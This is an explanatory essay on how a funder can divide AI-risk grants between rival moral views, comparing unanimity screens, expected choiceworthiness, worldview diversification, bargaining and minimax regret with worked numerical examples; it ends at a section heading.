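# Dividing AI risk funding between rival moral views: worldview diversification, moral parliaments and bargaining

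## Why moral views disagree about AI risk funding, and what a unanimity screen does

Donors who fund work on the risks of advanced AI have to choose among projects that thoughtful people rate very differently, for moral as well as factual reasons. Research that aims to keep AI from wiping out humanity looks like the best use of money to someone who thinks the loss of future generations would be the worst part of extinction. It looks good but not overwhelmingly so to someone who counts only people alive today. Some ethicists who put the prevention of extreme suffering first worry that this research could make the far future worse. A funder who cannot tell which view is right, or a foundation whose staff disagree, needs a rule for making grants when these views conflict.

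Philosophers and grantmakers have proposed several rules for funding projects when moral views disagree. A funder can support only projects that are harmless under every moral view it takes seriously. It can add up the views' verdicts on each project, weighting each verdict by how likely the view seems to be correct. It can also split the budget between views (worldview diversification), imagine an assembly in which delegates represent them (a moral parliament), work out a bargain between them, or give the money to several evaluators with different values. The first two rules are the simplest, and the others are easiest to understand as responses to their faults.

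### Worldviews and credences

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, described a worldview in 2018 as a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate)" beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The set includes moral beliefs, factual beliefs and beliefs about method, such as how far to trust a rough estimate. So two funders can agree that suffering matters most and still disagree about an AI research grant, because they expect different outcomes if the research succeeds.

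A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a funder's credences across rival worldviews add up to 1. Credences alone don't determine what the funder should do. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of ways to decide under moral uncertainty, illustrates this with a village that can feed itself by razing a forest, which would starve an endangered species of monkey. The decision-maker has a credence of 0.4 in a view that favours saving the forest and 0.3 in each of two views that favour razing it. The most likely single view favours saving the forest, but 60% of the credence favours razing it, and neither way of counting measures how much is at stake on each view.

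Three moral views are enough to show most of the conflicts in AI funding:

- On the **total view**, as Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, define it, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total, counting everybody who ever lives. An extra happy life makes the world better, so extinction costs all the lives that would have followed.
- The **present-people view** counts benefits and harms to people alive now and gives no weight to creating new people. Philosophers call a strict version of it presentism and the wider family "person-affecting" views.
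- On a **suffering-focused view**, preventing severe suffering takes priority over creating happiness. Holding it does not require thinking happiness worthless. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, groups it with other outlooks that in practice recommend making bad outcomes less likely rather than making wonderful ones more likely.

### Preventing extinction

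Suppose a grant lowers the chance that an AI system beyond human control kills everyone. On the total view, almost all of the benefit lies in the lives that come later. The essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues from roughly this view that nearly all of the expected value or disvalue of humanity's survival lies in futures where people or their successors settle space, because those futures contain so many more beings.

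Gloor worries about those same futures. If humanity dies out, large-scale space settlement becomes much less likely, and so do suffering risks (s-risks), which Sotala and Gloor define as outcomes that bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Gloor's example is an enormous future population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. A believer in the total view may well call that future excellent and worth bringing about, while Gloor counts it as an s-risk. They could agree on every fact about that future and still disagree about whether a grant that makes it more likely does good.

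Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, reaches a similar worry from the ethics of risk rather than from adding up suffering. The people who would live in a terrible future are not the people who would have enjoyed a splendid one, so gambling on the splendid future exposes some individuals, without their consent, to extreme harm for the benefit of others. A defender of the total view can reply that failing to create a flourishing civilisation is a vast loss. Knutsson denies that it is a loss at all, and compares it to a lifeless planet staying lifeless. Evidence about AI won't resolve this central disagreement.

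Evidence does bear on the narrower question of whether work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) raises or lowers the risk of extreme suffering. A nuclear war or pandemic would set technology back, but a superintelligent AI with alien goals would advance it and probably settle space, perhaps running vast numbers of suffering minds as tools or inside simulations. Preventing that outcome removes a source of suffering, so Gloor rates alignment work as probably positive even on a suffering-focused view, though with high variance. A near miss, in which developers aim an AI at human values and get them slightly wrong, could end worse than random goals would. For example, a botched attempt to create as many happy minds as possible might fill the universe with minds that suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* is less favorable,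 and says solving alignment appears neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. So a suffering-focused funder can reasonably give alignment research a small positive or small negative score. Gloor also advises such funders not to increase extinction risk, and considers extinction prevention a reasonable part of a compromise with people who hold other values.

### Deploying AI faster

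Speed divides the views along a different line. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligent AI to arrive, leaving future generations out of the sum. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without it. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching the technology kills everyone at once. Launching then lengthens expected life if

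(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the same formula would give a ceiling of about 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom's model lets people wait while safety research improves the odds, the best delay is often a few years and sometimes none. Funders with a present-people view therefore still have reason to pay for alignment research, since a catastrophe would kill the people they care about, but they have little reason to accept a long delay. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, points out that some parameter settings favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of doom, and that the focus on people alive today departs from Bostrom's earlier work on the far future. Bostrom warns in a preface to the forum version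 of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall verdict would have to include factors the paper leaves out.

A rough calculation shows how the total view can favor delaying superintelligence when the present-people view strongly opposes it. If a one-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and superintelligence would have prevented every death in that year (an assumption that favors speed), the delay results in about 62 million deaths. With around 8 billion people alive, the lower risk saves 80,000 of them in expectation, less than half a day's deaths. Greaves and Ord assume, for illustration, that humanity will last another million years with 7 billion new people each century. That makes 70 trillion future lives, and the lower risk saves 700 million of them in expectation, more than eleven times the number lost to the delay.

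A suffering-focused funder has no obvious side to take here. Faster cures relieve a great deal of pain, but a faster AI race may also be more careless, and Knutsson lists avoiding AI arms races among the measures people have proposed against astronomical suffering.

### The unanimity screen

Given these disagreements, a cautious funder may want to pay only for work that nobody's moral view condemns. A unanimity screen is a procedure for selecting that work.

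1. The funder lists the worldviews it takes seriously.
2. It scores every project by the standards of each worldview, with zero meaning no better and no worse than leaving the money unspent.
3. It strikes out any project that meets an objection. In the weak form of the screen an objection is a negative score. In the strict form a zero is enough, so a project survives only if it does some good on every view.
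4. It ranks the survivors and funds them from the top down.

The main attraction of the weak screen is that the outcome is no worse, by any view's standards, than if the funder had kept the money. Economists call a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off a Pareto improvement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the same idea to moral theories, requiring that an acceptable deal leave none of them below the status quo. A funder who makes only grants that pass the weak screen meets that standard. If the suffering-focused view turns out to be correct, the funder will at least not have paid to make things worse by that view's standards.

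The veto also needs little information. The funder only has to know whether each project is better or worse than nothing by each view's own standards. This doesn't require deciding how many future lives equal one averted case of torture, a comparison that many philosophers doubt anyone can make. But if several projects pass and none is best on every view, ranking them requires some way to trade one view's gains against another's, which raises the same problem of comparison.

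Some writers on suffering risks (s-risks) recommend something close to the screen. Gloor advises people who are unsure where they stand to look for work that has a large positive impact according to both hopeful and suffering-focused outlooks. Sotala and Gloor present preventing s-risks as a common interest of many value systems. Knutsson's position amounts to the weak screen with a veto for only one view, since he would generally limit measures against extinction to those that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

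The idea also has a distant precedent in a seventeenth-century dispute described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenist theologians held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

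A veto takes no account of how probable a view is. A view with a credence of 0.001 blocks a project as firmly as one with a credence of 0.5. Rethink Priorities finds the same weakness in a related rule called maximin. Under maximin, the funder judges each option by the lowest score it gets on any view, then picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Someone following this rule who has a tiny credence in the view that felling a tree is as bad as killing many people will leave the tree standing, whatever else depends on it.

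The result therefore depends heavily on which views are listed in step 1. Greaves and Ord mention, as a logical curiosity, a "Reverse Total View" on which every outcome is exactly as bad as the total view makes it good. If both views are on the list, the strict screen rejects every project, since no project can be good on both. The funder has to leave such views out, but any cut-off for doing so, such as a 1% or 5% probability that a view is correct, requires the judgements of probability that the veto seemed to make unnecessary.

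### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known alternative uses both probability and stakes. Under the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the funder treats moral uncertainty the way a gambler treats uncertainty about dice. For each project A it calculates

EC(A) = Σᵢ pᵢ × sᵢ(A),

where pᵢ is the credence in worldview i and sᵢ(A) is the score of project A on that worldview. The sum runs over all the worldviews, and the funder picks the project with the highest total. An objection becomes a negative number that larger positive ones can outweigh.

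The argument for the rule is that the size of a possible mistake matters as well as its likelihood. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an act with a 51% chance of being slightly wrong seems better than an act with a 49% chance of being an atrocity, but a rule based only on the likeliest view favors the second act. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify two main criticisms. The formula makes sense only if all the scores are on one scale, and it can lead to fanaticism, in which a view the funder thinks improbable determines the decision because its stakes are enormous.

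Greaves and Ord show how easily this can happen. Suppose that today's 7 billion people could each give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to lower the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Their combined sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives. On the total view, the gain is the 700 million future lives calculated above, for a net benefit of 693 million. On a person-affecting view that counts only present people, the 7 million is pure loss. The total view's net benefit is 99 times that loss, so the total view determines the choice if credence in it exceeds about 1% of the credence in the person-affecting view. For a project to settle 100,000 planets, they find a ratio of 100 million to one, so practically any credence in the total view is enough.

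Both figures assume that a unit of well-being for someone alive today is worth the same on each view. Greaves and Ord warn that the total view may or may not dominate under other ways of matching the views' scales. They also have some sympathy with readers who would treat the result as a reason to reject the formula.

A strongly suffering-focused view can dominate in the same way as the total view. Greaves and Ord observe that a rival can resist the total view only if its preference for the riskier option grows without limit as the future population grows. They doubt that any serious theory they left out would meet this condition, but a strongly suffering-focused view can. If some fixed share of future people will suffer terribly, and no amount of happiness makes up for it, then the future gets worse without limit as it gets bigger. For a funder with credence in both views, the stakes are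 astronomical on both sides, and the answer depends on its credences and on how it has matched the two views' scales of value.

One way to block fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any threshold looks arbitrary and that many ignored risks can add up to a large one. Capping the value an outcome can have also blocks it, but implies that saving a life matters less when many others have already been saved.

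### A $100 million example

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder has $100 million for AI projects and credences of 0.5 in the total view, 0.3 in the present-people view and 0.2 in a suffering-focused view. It could fund four kinds of work: alignment research to prevent extinction, research to prevent extreme suffering caused by AI, a system for reporting AI incidents, and a programme to speed up medical AI. The table gives the score of each per $1 million. Returns are constant, so the hundredth million does as much as the first, and all the scores share one scale.

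| Project | Total view (0.5) | Present-people view (0.3) | Suffering-focused view (0.2) | Credence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research against extinction | 10 | 4 | −2 | 5.8 |
| Research on preventing AI-caused extreme suffering | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| AI incident reporting | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Faster medical AI | −5 | 8 | 0 | −0.1 |

Medical AI gets −5 on the total view because the funder assumes the programme would also speed up the development of more dangerous systems. The −2 for alignment research reflects the fear of near misses, and Gloor would probably replace it with a small positive number.

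The weak screen removes alignment research, because of its −2, and medical AI, because of its −5, leaving incident reporting and suffering research. The strict screen also removes suffering research, which scores 0 on the present-people view, so only incident reporting is left. If the funder ranks the two options left by the weak screen by credence-weighted score, incident reporting comes first, with 4.1 to suffering research's 2.5. Because returns are constant, all $100 million then goes to incident reporting under either screen, for a value of 400 on the total view, 500 on the present-people view and 300 on the suffering-focused view.

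Maximising expected choiceworthiness instead gives the whole budget to alignment research, which has the highest score of the four projects: (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × −2) = 5.8. This allocation is worth 1,000 on the total view, 400 on the present-people view and −200 on the suffering-focused view. Open Philanthropy likewise expected that judging all its grants by one common measure would probably have put all its resources behind a single worldview. Most real grants face diminishing returns, which would reduce this concentration because the funder would move on to the next project once the best uses of money in the first ran out.

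The screen leaves no moral view worse off than if the budget went unspent. But to avoid a 200-point loss on the suffering-focused view, it gives up 600 points that the money could have gained on the total view.

Whether a project passes the screen depends only on the sign of each view's score, whereas expected choiceworthiness also depends on the size of the scores. If the suffering-focused score for alignment research rose from −0.1 to 0, the project would pass the weak screen, beat incident reporting, and receive all $100 million. The same change would barely affect its expected choiceworthiness, and the score would have to fall below −10.5 before incident reporting overtook alignment research under that rule. This counts against the screen, because it is unclear whether alignment work raises or lowers the risk of extreme suffering, and a funder can defend a guess about the score's rough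 size more easily than a guess about its sign.

Changing the scale has the opposite effect. Tripling all the suffering-focused scores doesn't change that view's ranking of the projects, but it makes expected choiceworthiness give the whole budget to suffering research instead of alignment. It also reverses the ranking step of the weak screen, which now puts suffering research (6.5) ahead of incident reporting (5.3). Incident reporting is still the only project that passes the strict screen.

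Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.99 in the present-people view and 0.01 in the total view. On the table's scores, medical AI has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 7.87. If the total view's scores are multiplied by 1,000 to represent the trillions of lives that might follow, medical AI falls to about −42 and alignment research rises to about 104. The unanimity screen rules out medical AI in both cases, because it treats a score of −5 as an objection just as it does a score of −5,000.

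## Splitting the budget between worldviews

A funder can also give each worldview its own share of the budget, so that no view has a veto and no single calculation allocates all the money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined this practice in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) as putting significant resources behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible. The definition doesn't set the size of each share, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy had no formula for doing so.

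In 2018 Open Philanthropy published a tentative procedure:

1. The funder lists the worldviews it finds plausible. Open Philanthropy's main three were a long-termist view, which judges grants by their effect on the long-run future, and two near-termist views, one that counts animals and one that counts only humans.
2. It gives each worldview a weight. One suggestion was the probability that the funder would endorse the view after a long process of reflection.
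3. It adjusts the weights, for example to give more to a view on which much more is at stake, or to keep expertise in a useful field.
4. It divides its capital into buckets. Staff judge the grants in each bucket by the standards of that worldview, including whether to spend the money now or save it.

The biggest change in the 2018 plan was to judge different kinds of grants by separate standards. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had tried, where it could, to compare every grant with giving cash to poor people. Under the new plan, it would compare an AI safety grant with other ways of improving the long-run future, without having to estimate the grant's value in cash transfers.

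There is a good case for not splitting at all. Karnofsky compares campaigns to free hens from cages with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies bed nets. The campaigns spare about 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gets two years of a life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. For $100, the malaria charity saves about one year of human life, while the campaigns buy the equivalent of 10,000 hen-years. A funder who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen-year should still choose the hens, by a factor of 100. One who thinks chickens don't suffer in a way that matters should choose the bed nets. The two options are about equally good only if a human year is worth close to 10,000 hen-years, which would be a strange coincidence. So the best grants under one worldview are probably much better than the best grants under the others. A funder who wants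 to do as much good as possible, and who doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing, has reason to spend the whole budget on their best guess.

### Diminishing returns

Karnofsky's main reply is that a large funder runs out of good grants. He guessed that once giving in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk reached tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much.

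A footnote to *Worldview Diversification* gives a numerical example of this. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and grants on the best one do five times as much good as grants on each of the other nine. If a tenth of the budget does one unit of good on an ordinary view, ten equal shares produce 5 + 9 = 14 units. Giving the best view the whole budget, ten times its equal share, only doubles its 5 units to 10.

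If the best view is k times as good as each of the others, splitting produces k + 9 units and concentrating produces 2k, so splitting produces more only when k is below 9. At k = 1,000, splitting produces 1,009 units and concentrating produces 2,000. Karnofsky accepts this limit and says that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

The arithmetic also doesn't support equal shares. If every tenfold increase in spending doubled the good done, at any scale, the best allocation in the five-to-one case would give about 53% of the budget to the leading view and 5% to each of the others, producing 15.7 units. With a thousandfold lead, the other nine views together would get less than 0.05%.

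A second footnote allows for large mistakes. It supposes that one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units per share and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which ones. Equal shares are then certain to fund the valuable one and produce at least 1,008 units. Concentrating on the apparent best has a 10% chance of funding the worldview worth 1,000, a 10% chance of funding the one worth nothing and an 80% chance of producing the expected 5 per share. That averages 104 units for one share, and about 208 for the whole budget, because ten times the money does only twice the good. With this uncertainty, splitting looks nearly five times as good, but only because of diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, concentrating would produce 1,040 units on average and splitting about 1,011.

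This argument suits large foundations best. Karnofsky does not recommend diversification to someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year, and notes that cash transfers to the global poor can absorb a great deal of money before returns fall. The argument also assumes that the leading worldview is not too far ahead. Karnofsky tends to think that the plausible worldviews are roughly comparable, but Greaves and Ord's examples gave ratios of 99 to one and 100 million to one between the total view and a view that counts only present people. If a funder accepts those ratios, diminishing returns do little to offset the total view's advantage.

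A funder who splits a budget only because of diminishing returns is still maximising expected choiceworthiness, with more realistic assumptions about how far money goes. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) argues that this rule produces shares matching the funder's credences only by coincidence, for instance when returns fall at exactly the right rate. In the paper's example, a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming pills are five times as valuable as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory that reverses the ranking. With constant returns, the rule sends every dollar to deworming.

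### No common scale

All of these sums require a common unit of good across worldviews, which may not exist. Open Philanthropy illustrated the difficulty with its two near-termist views. On the animal-inclusive view, improving a chicken's life is worth at least 1% as much as improving a human's, but on the human-centric view it is worth nothing.

A funder with a credence of 0.5 in each view can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, depending on whether it measures value in human or chicken lives. In human lives, a chicken is worth 0.01 on the animal-inclusive view and 0 on the human-centric view, which averages to 0.005, or 200 chickens to one human. In chicken lives, a human is worth 100 on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. If that number is a billion, the average is about 500 million chickens to one human. Under Karnofsky's cost figures,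 a dollar buys 10,000 times as many hen-years as human years, so the hen campaigns win by a factor of 50 when the funder measures in human lives, and bed nets win by a factor of 50,000 when it measures in chicken lives.

Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive, because more seems to be at stake if animals count. But it knew of no clear principle for choosing a method, and suggested that the views might be incommensurable, meaning that there is no conversion rate between the things they value. The same problem arises with the total view and the present-people view, where the choice of a common scale can determine the result.

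Some people reject long-termism because they distrust speculative estimates about the far future, which have a poor reputation. An expected-value calculation would handle their doubt by giving it a probability and then multiplying by one of those same estimates. Open Philanthropy thought this begged the question.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a later statement of the policy, calls incommensurability the most compelling reason to split the budget, but concedes that many philosophers would dispute it. The organisation allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

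The lack of a common scale is a better argument for splitting AI funding than diminishing returns, since it applies even when one view claims enormous stakes. But it is mainly an argument against the alternative, and doesn't show that a view with a credence of 0.3 should control 30% of the money. Open Philanthropy itself called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled". It also wanted to give more to views with more "total value at stake", which requires some of the comparison it had just questioned. It expected to settle on a compromise.

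Kaczmarek and colleagues argue for proportional shares by treating each moral theory as an economic agent that owns a share of the donor's fortune equal to the donor's credence in it. Agents may make deals, but none has to accept an outcome worse than it would get if each agent spent its share separately. This starting point rests on many people's intuition that a donor torn between causes, such as deworming and soup kitchens, should give something to each. Readers who don't share that intuition will need one of the other arguments for proportional shares.

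### Agreements behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky also asks what people with different values would agree to if they had to negotiate before knowing which of them would be rich. They might promise that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on each person's favourite cause, until returns diminish. This thought experiment resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", though Karnofsky notes that the set-up differs.

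With ten people and the earlier assumption about returns, the rich person achieves 1 unit for their own cause instead of 2 by keeping the promise. If each person has a one-in-ten chance of being rich, each can expect 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units by their own standards without the promise, but is sure of 1 with it. Nobody has to compare one person's units with another's, so the argument works even if the values are incommensurable.

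The argument still depends on diminishing returns. If the rich person could do 10 units of good alone, everybody would expect 1 unit with or without the promise. It also assumes that the causes don't damage one another, since few people would promise money to a project they thought harmful. A funder confident in one worldview can object that nobody made this promise, so they aren't bound by it. Karnofsky presents the argument as a rough outline of an appealing principle, useful especially to funders who can't reliably compare good across worldviews.

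### Outlier opportunities

In a hypothetical from Open Philanthropy, a funder is dividing $100 million between cage-free campaigns and the charities ranked highest by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, while the GiveWell charities improve one human year per $500. The funder values a chicken-year at 0.5% of a human year, so a dollar spent on the campaigns is worth 5 human years, 2,500 times as much as a dollar given to the GiveWell charities. The funder therefore gives the whole $100 million to the campaigns.

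Then somebody finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million, and no one else will pay for it. At 2 human years per dollar, it is 1,000 times as good as the usual human charities but less than half as good as the chicken campaigns, so a funder that maximises expected value turns it down. Open Philanthropy thought the intuitive case for paying was strong, because the grant would achieve something extraordinary on one plausible worldview while giving up only a modest, ordinary amount of good on another. It called this reasoning the outlier opportunities principle.

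A human-centric bucket would certainly fund the treatment, but the principle justifies only that one grant. It gives no reason to spend the rest of the bucket on charities that are 2,500 times worse by the funder's own estimate. Open Philanthropy suggested that the first money spent on a worldview might in many cases be an outlier, since it pays for staff who can find the best grants and advise other donors, but called this highly debatable in any particular case. Where it is true, it justifies a minimum budget for that worldview, but that budget could be a far smaller share of the total than the funder's credence in the worldview.

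Karnofsky also lists some practical benefits. Staff who know several fields can move money quickly if the organisation changes its mind, and they can advise donors with other values. A funder that backs long shots in ten fields and never succeeds learns that something is wrong, whereas failure in a single field might just be bad luck. These benefits are weaker for a funder that works only on AI, because its buckets will share many experts and the same assumptions about the technology.

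### The $100 million example

The invented funder has credences of 0.5 in the total view, 0.3 in the present-people view and 0.2 in the suffering-focused view. Splitting the budget by credence produces buckets of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. Each bucket funds the project that scores highest on its worldview: alignment research for the total view, faster medical AI for the present-people view, and research on preventing AI-caused extreme suffering for the suffering-focused view.

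| Spending | Total view | Present-people view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million on alignment research | 500 | 200 | −100 |
| $30 million on faster medical AI | −150 | 240 | 0 |
| $20 million on suffering research | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| **Whole split** | **370** | **440** | **100** |
| $100 million on incident reporting | 400 | 500 | 300 |

The split scores worse on every view than spending everything on incident reporting, the option selected by the unanimity screen. Projects in different buckets partly cancel each other's gains. On the total view, the medical AI programme cancels 150 of the 500 points from alignment research. On the suffering-focused view, alignment research cancels half of the 200 points from suffering research. If neither the medical AI programme nor alignment research did harm on any view, the split would score 520 on the total view and beat incident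 reporting there. Incident reporting would still lead on the other two views because it scores fairly well on all three.

No bucket can fix this alone. If the $50 million bucket alone switched to incident reporting, it would produce 200 points on the total view instead of 500. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a purer case, in which a donor is torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. Splitting the money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme leaves the population as it was, so the donor might as well have wasted it. Both theories rate funding bed nets as better than achieving nothing, yet each recommends its own programme however the other half of the money is spent. Derek Parfit called this kind of trap an Each-We Dilemma, and escaping it takes some agreement between the buckets.

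Splitting can do better than the screen. Soup kitchens and deworming pills don't interfere with each other, so splitting money between them causes no such waste. In the AI example, if incident reporting scored 3, 4 and 0.5 per $1 million instead of 4, 5 and 3, it would still be the only project to pass the strict screen, but every view would do better under the split.

Even with the original numbers, the split is better on all three views than leaving the money unspent, although two of its three grants would fail the screen individually. A funder could therefore apply the no-harm test to the whole portfolio and approve grants that a project-by-project veto would block. But the portfolio won't always pass. With credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it would score −40 on the suffering-focused view. The allocation is also less sensitive to the scores than under the other two rules. Tripling all the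 suffering-focused scores doesn't change it, and neither does moving that view's score for alignment research from −0.1 to 0.

The example is a problem for the veil-of-ignorance argument, however. Because returns are constant, a lottery that gave one of the three views the whole budget, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, would have the same expected values as the split (370, 440 and 100). People with these views would therefore gain nothing by agreeing to split the budget, though they would all gain by agreeing to fund incident reporting.

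### Shifting exchange rates

Fixed buckets can waste money even when the projects don't conflict. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) considers a funder that spends a set amount on each of two causes every year, and measures the good done for one cause in "greens" and for the other in "reds".

In the first year, the funder makes one grant worth 10 greens when the money could have bought 2 reds, and another worth 3 reds when the money could have bought 5 greens. These choices imply that a green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds. The next year, opportunities get worse for green and better for red, but the budgets stay the same. The funder now makes a grant worth 4 greens when the money could have bought 6 reds. That choice implies that a green is worth at least 1.5 reds, which contradicts the first year's range.

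The contradiction left the funder with fewer reds and greens than it could have had. It could have moved money from red to green in the first year, losing 3 reds and gaining 5 greens, and moved it back in the second, losing 4 greens and gaining 6 reds. It would have ended up with 1 more green and 3 more reds, a Pareto improvement it missed because the shares were fixed.

A defender of buckets can accept that the exchange rate changes, since there may be no correct rate between incommensurable values. The missed gain is harder to defend, because both causes do worse by their own standards, and we can tell this without a common scale.

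Much of the loss comes from fixing the budget each year, which would be wasteful even for a funder with one worldview. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan partly avoids this loss by letting each bucket save. In Sempere's example, the red bucket could save some money for the better year, but the green bucket would have to borrow from its own future budget or from red. Loans are risky because the people running an AI bucket may become more alarmed every year, keep borrowing, and never reach the calm year in which they planned to repay. Borrowing from red would also weaken one purpose of separate buckets, which is to protect the rest of the money if one worldview is badly mistaken. Large swings in funding would also hurt the organisations that depend on it.

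Sempere agrees that trading between worldviews could fix this flaw, but dislikes that the exchange rates would depend on each side's bargaining position and stubbornness. Sempere would prefer the funder to estimate how much it values each cause relative to the others and then equalise marginal returns, but acknowledges that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. This is a serious obstacle for alignment research, because on some views it is unclear whether the work does good or harm. The objection is strongest against rigid annual shares, and Sempere thought Open Philanthropy's real system was probably more sophisticated than that.

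### Which worldviews get a bucket

Any split depends on which worldviews the funder lists, and an equal split also depends on how the funder counts them. Open Philanthropy treated animal-inclusive and human-centric long-termism as nearly one view, because they recommend similar grants. In an equal split with two near-termist buckets, long-termism gets a third of the money if these count as one view and half if they count as two. Weighting by credence removes this problem, but the funder still has to decide which views deserve any credence.

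In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2024) supports diversification but argues that the usual list of worldviews can't justify how effective altruists (donors who use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can) spend their money. Funders seem to need a near-termist view that counts only humans to justify giving to global health, because if a near-termist counts animals, huge numbers of shrimp may take priority over poor people. But the humans-only view requires ignoring animals and perhaps future people too, and Chappell doesn't find either position especially plausible.

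Chappell proposes three different buckets: pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in human capacities, and high-impact long shots. Global health belongs in the second, because healthy people go on to do useful things. Under this scheme, funders mostly disagree about how far to trust speculative estimates and how much improving human lives is worth once they count later benefits. Chappell thinks it is more reasonable to be unsure about those largely empirical questions than about whether animals or future people matter.

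Commenters on the essay doubted that the new list would leave existing grants in place. One argued that a bucket for human capacities would favour people with the best prospects of contributing to society, and might abandon those in extreme poverty. Chappell replied that saving lives is so much cheaper in poor countries that the difference in cost probably outweighs any difference in later contributions. Another commenter said that many people give to global health because they value saving human lives for its own sake, and that the list left out this reason.

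Chappell's criticism affects how a funder would group AI projects into buckets. The three views in the $100 million example differ over population ethics and suffering. A funder who sorted projects by how speculative they are might put alignment research and research on AI-caused suffering in the same long-shot bucket, where they would compete for money instead of having separate budgets as in the original split.

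### Splitting as protection against a bad guess

Statisticians have a different defence of splitting, which applies even when returns are constant. The economist Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a fatal disease called x-pox that will infect everyone in a community. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole community either lives or dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive.

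A Bayesian decision-maker who maximises expected survival is indifferent between these policies when the odds are even, but at odds of 51 to 49 gives everyone the treatment more likely to work. Someone who wants to make the worst outcome as good as possible gives each treatment to half the community. Manski thinks there is a reasonable case for either.

A related rule, minimax regret, applies more widely. Regret is the gap between what the funder achieved and the most it could have achieved had it known the truth, and the rule picks the allocation whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a dollar spent on project A might do anything from 0 to a units of good, and a dollar spent on project B anything from 0 to b. If a share s of the budget goes to A, the funder's regret per dollar could be as high as s × b, if A turns out worthless and B is at its best, or (1 − s) × a in the opposite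 case. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

s = a / (a + b).

Minimax regret splits the money equally only when the two projects have the same best case. If project A's best case is ten times as good as project B's, A should get 91% of the money under this rule. A Bayesian assuming constant returns would instead put everything into the project with the higher expected value. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, Manski proves that minimax regret leads to divided allocations in a large class of planning problems.

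Equal shares also follow from a result about investment by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal. As *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* explains, an investor who guards against the worst case should move towards splitting their money equally among all N options as they become less sure of the model behind every option. Keeping the money is one of the N options, so deep uncertainty is not a reason to keep it all. The result applies to donations only if the uncertainty is similarly deep for every charity and money given to one doesn't change what the others achieve. The second condition may fail in AI, where a programme that speeds up the technology leaves safety researchers less time.

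Moral disagreement fits these models less well than medical uncertainty does. Manski points out that if x-pox came in two waves, the agency could treat the first wave both ways and learn how to treat the second. A funder that splits its money can learn whether a research programme produces results, but not whether the total view is correct. Minimax regret also compares the size of regrets, so applying it across moral views requires the common scale that incommensurability rules out. In the $100 million example, where the scores do share a scale, a funder following the rule would spend about $30 million on alignment research, $43 million on suffering research, $26 million on incident reporting and nothing on medical AI. The split would be the same whatever the funder's credences.

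Playing safe may also be the wrong approach to helping others. Suppose a funder can either take a 60% chance of helping both of two people or help one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. Each person has a 60% chance of being helped by the gamble and a 50% chance under the safe option, so both would want the funder to gamble. Coefficient Giving similarly says that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors, because they face nothing like bankruptcy if their budget achieves nothing.

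## How Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have split their money

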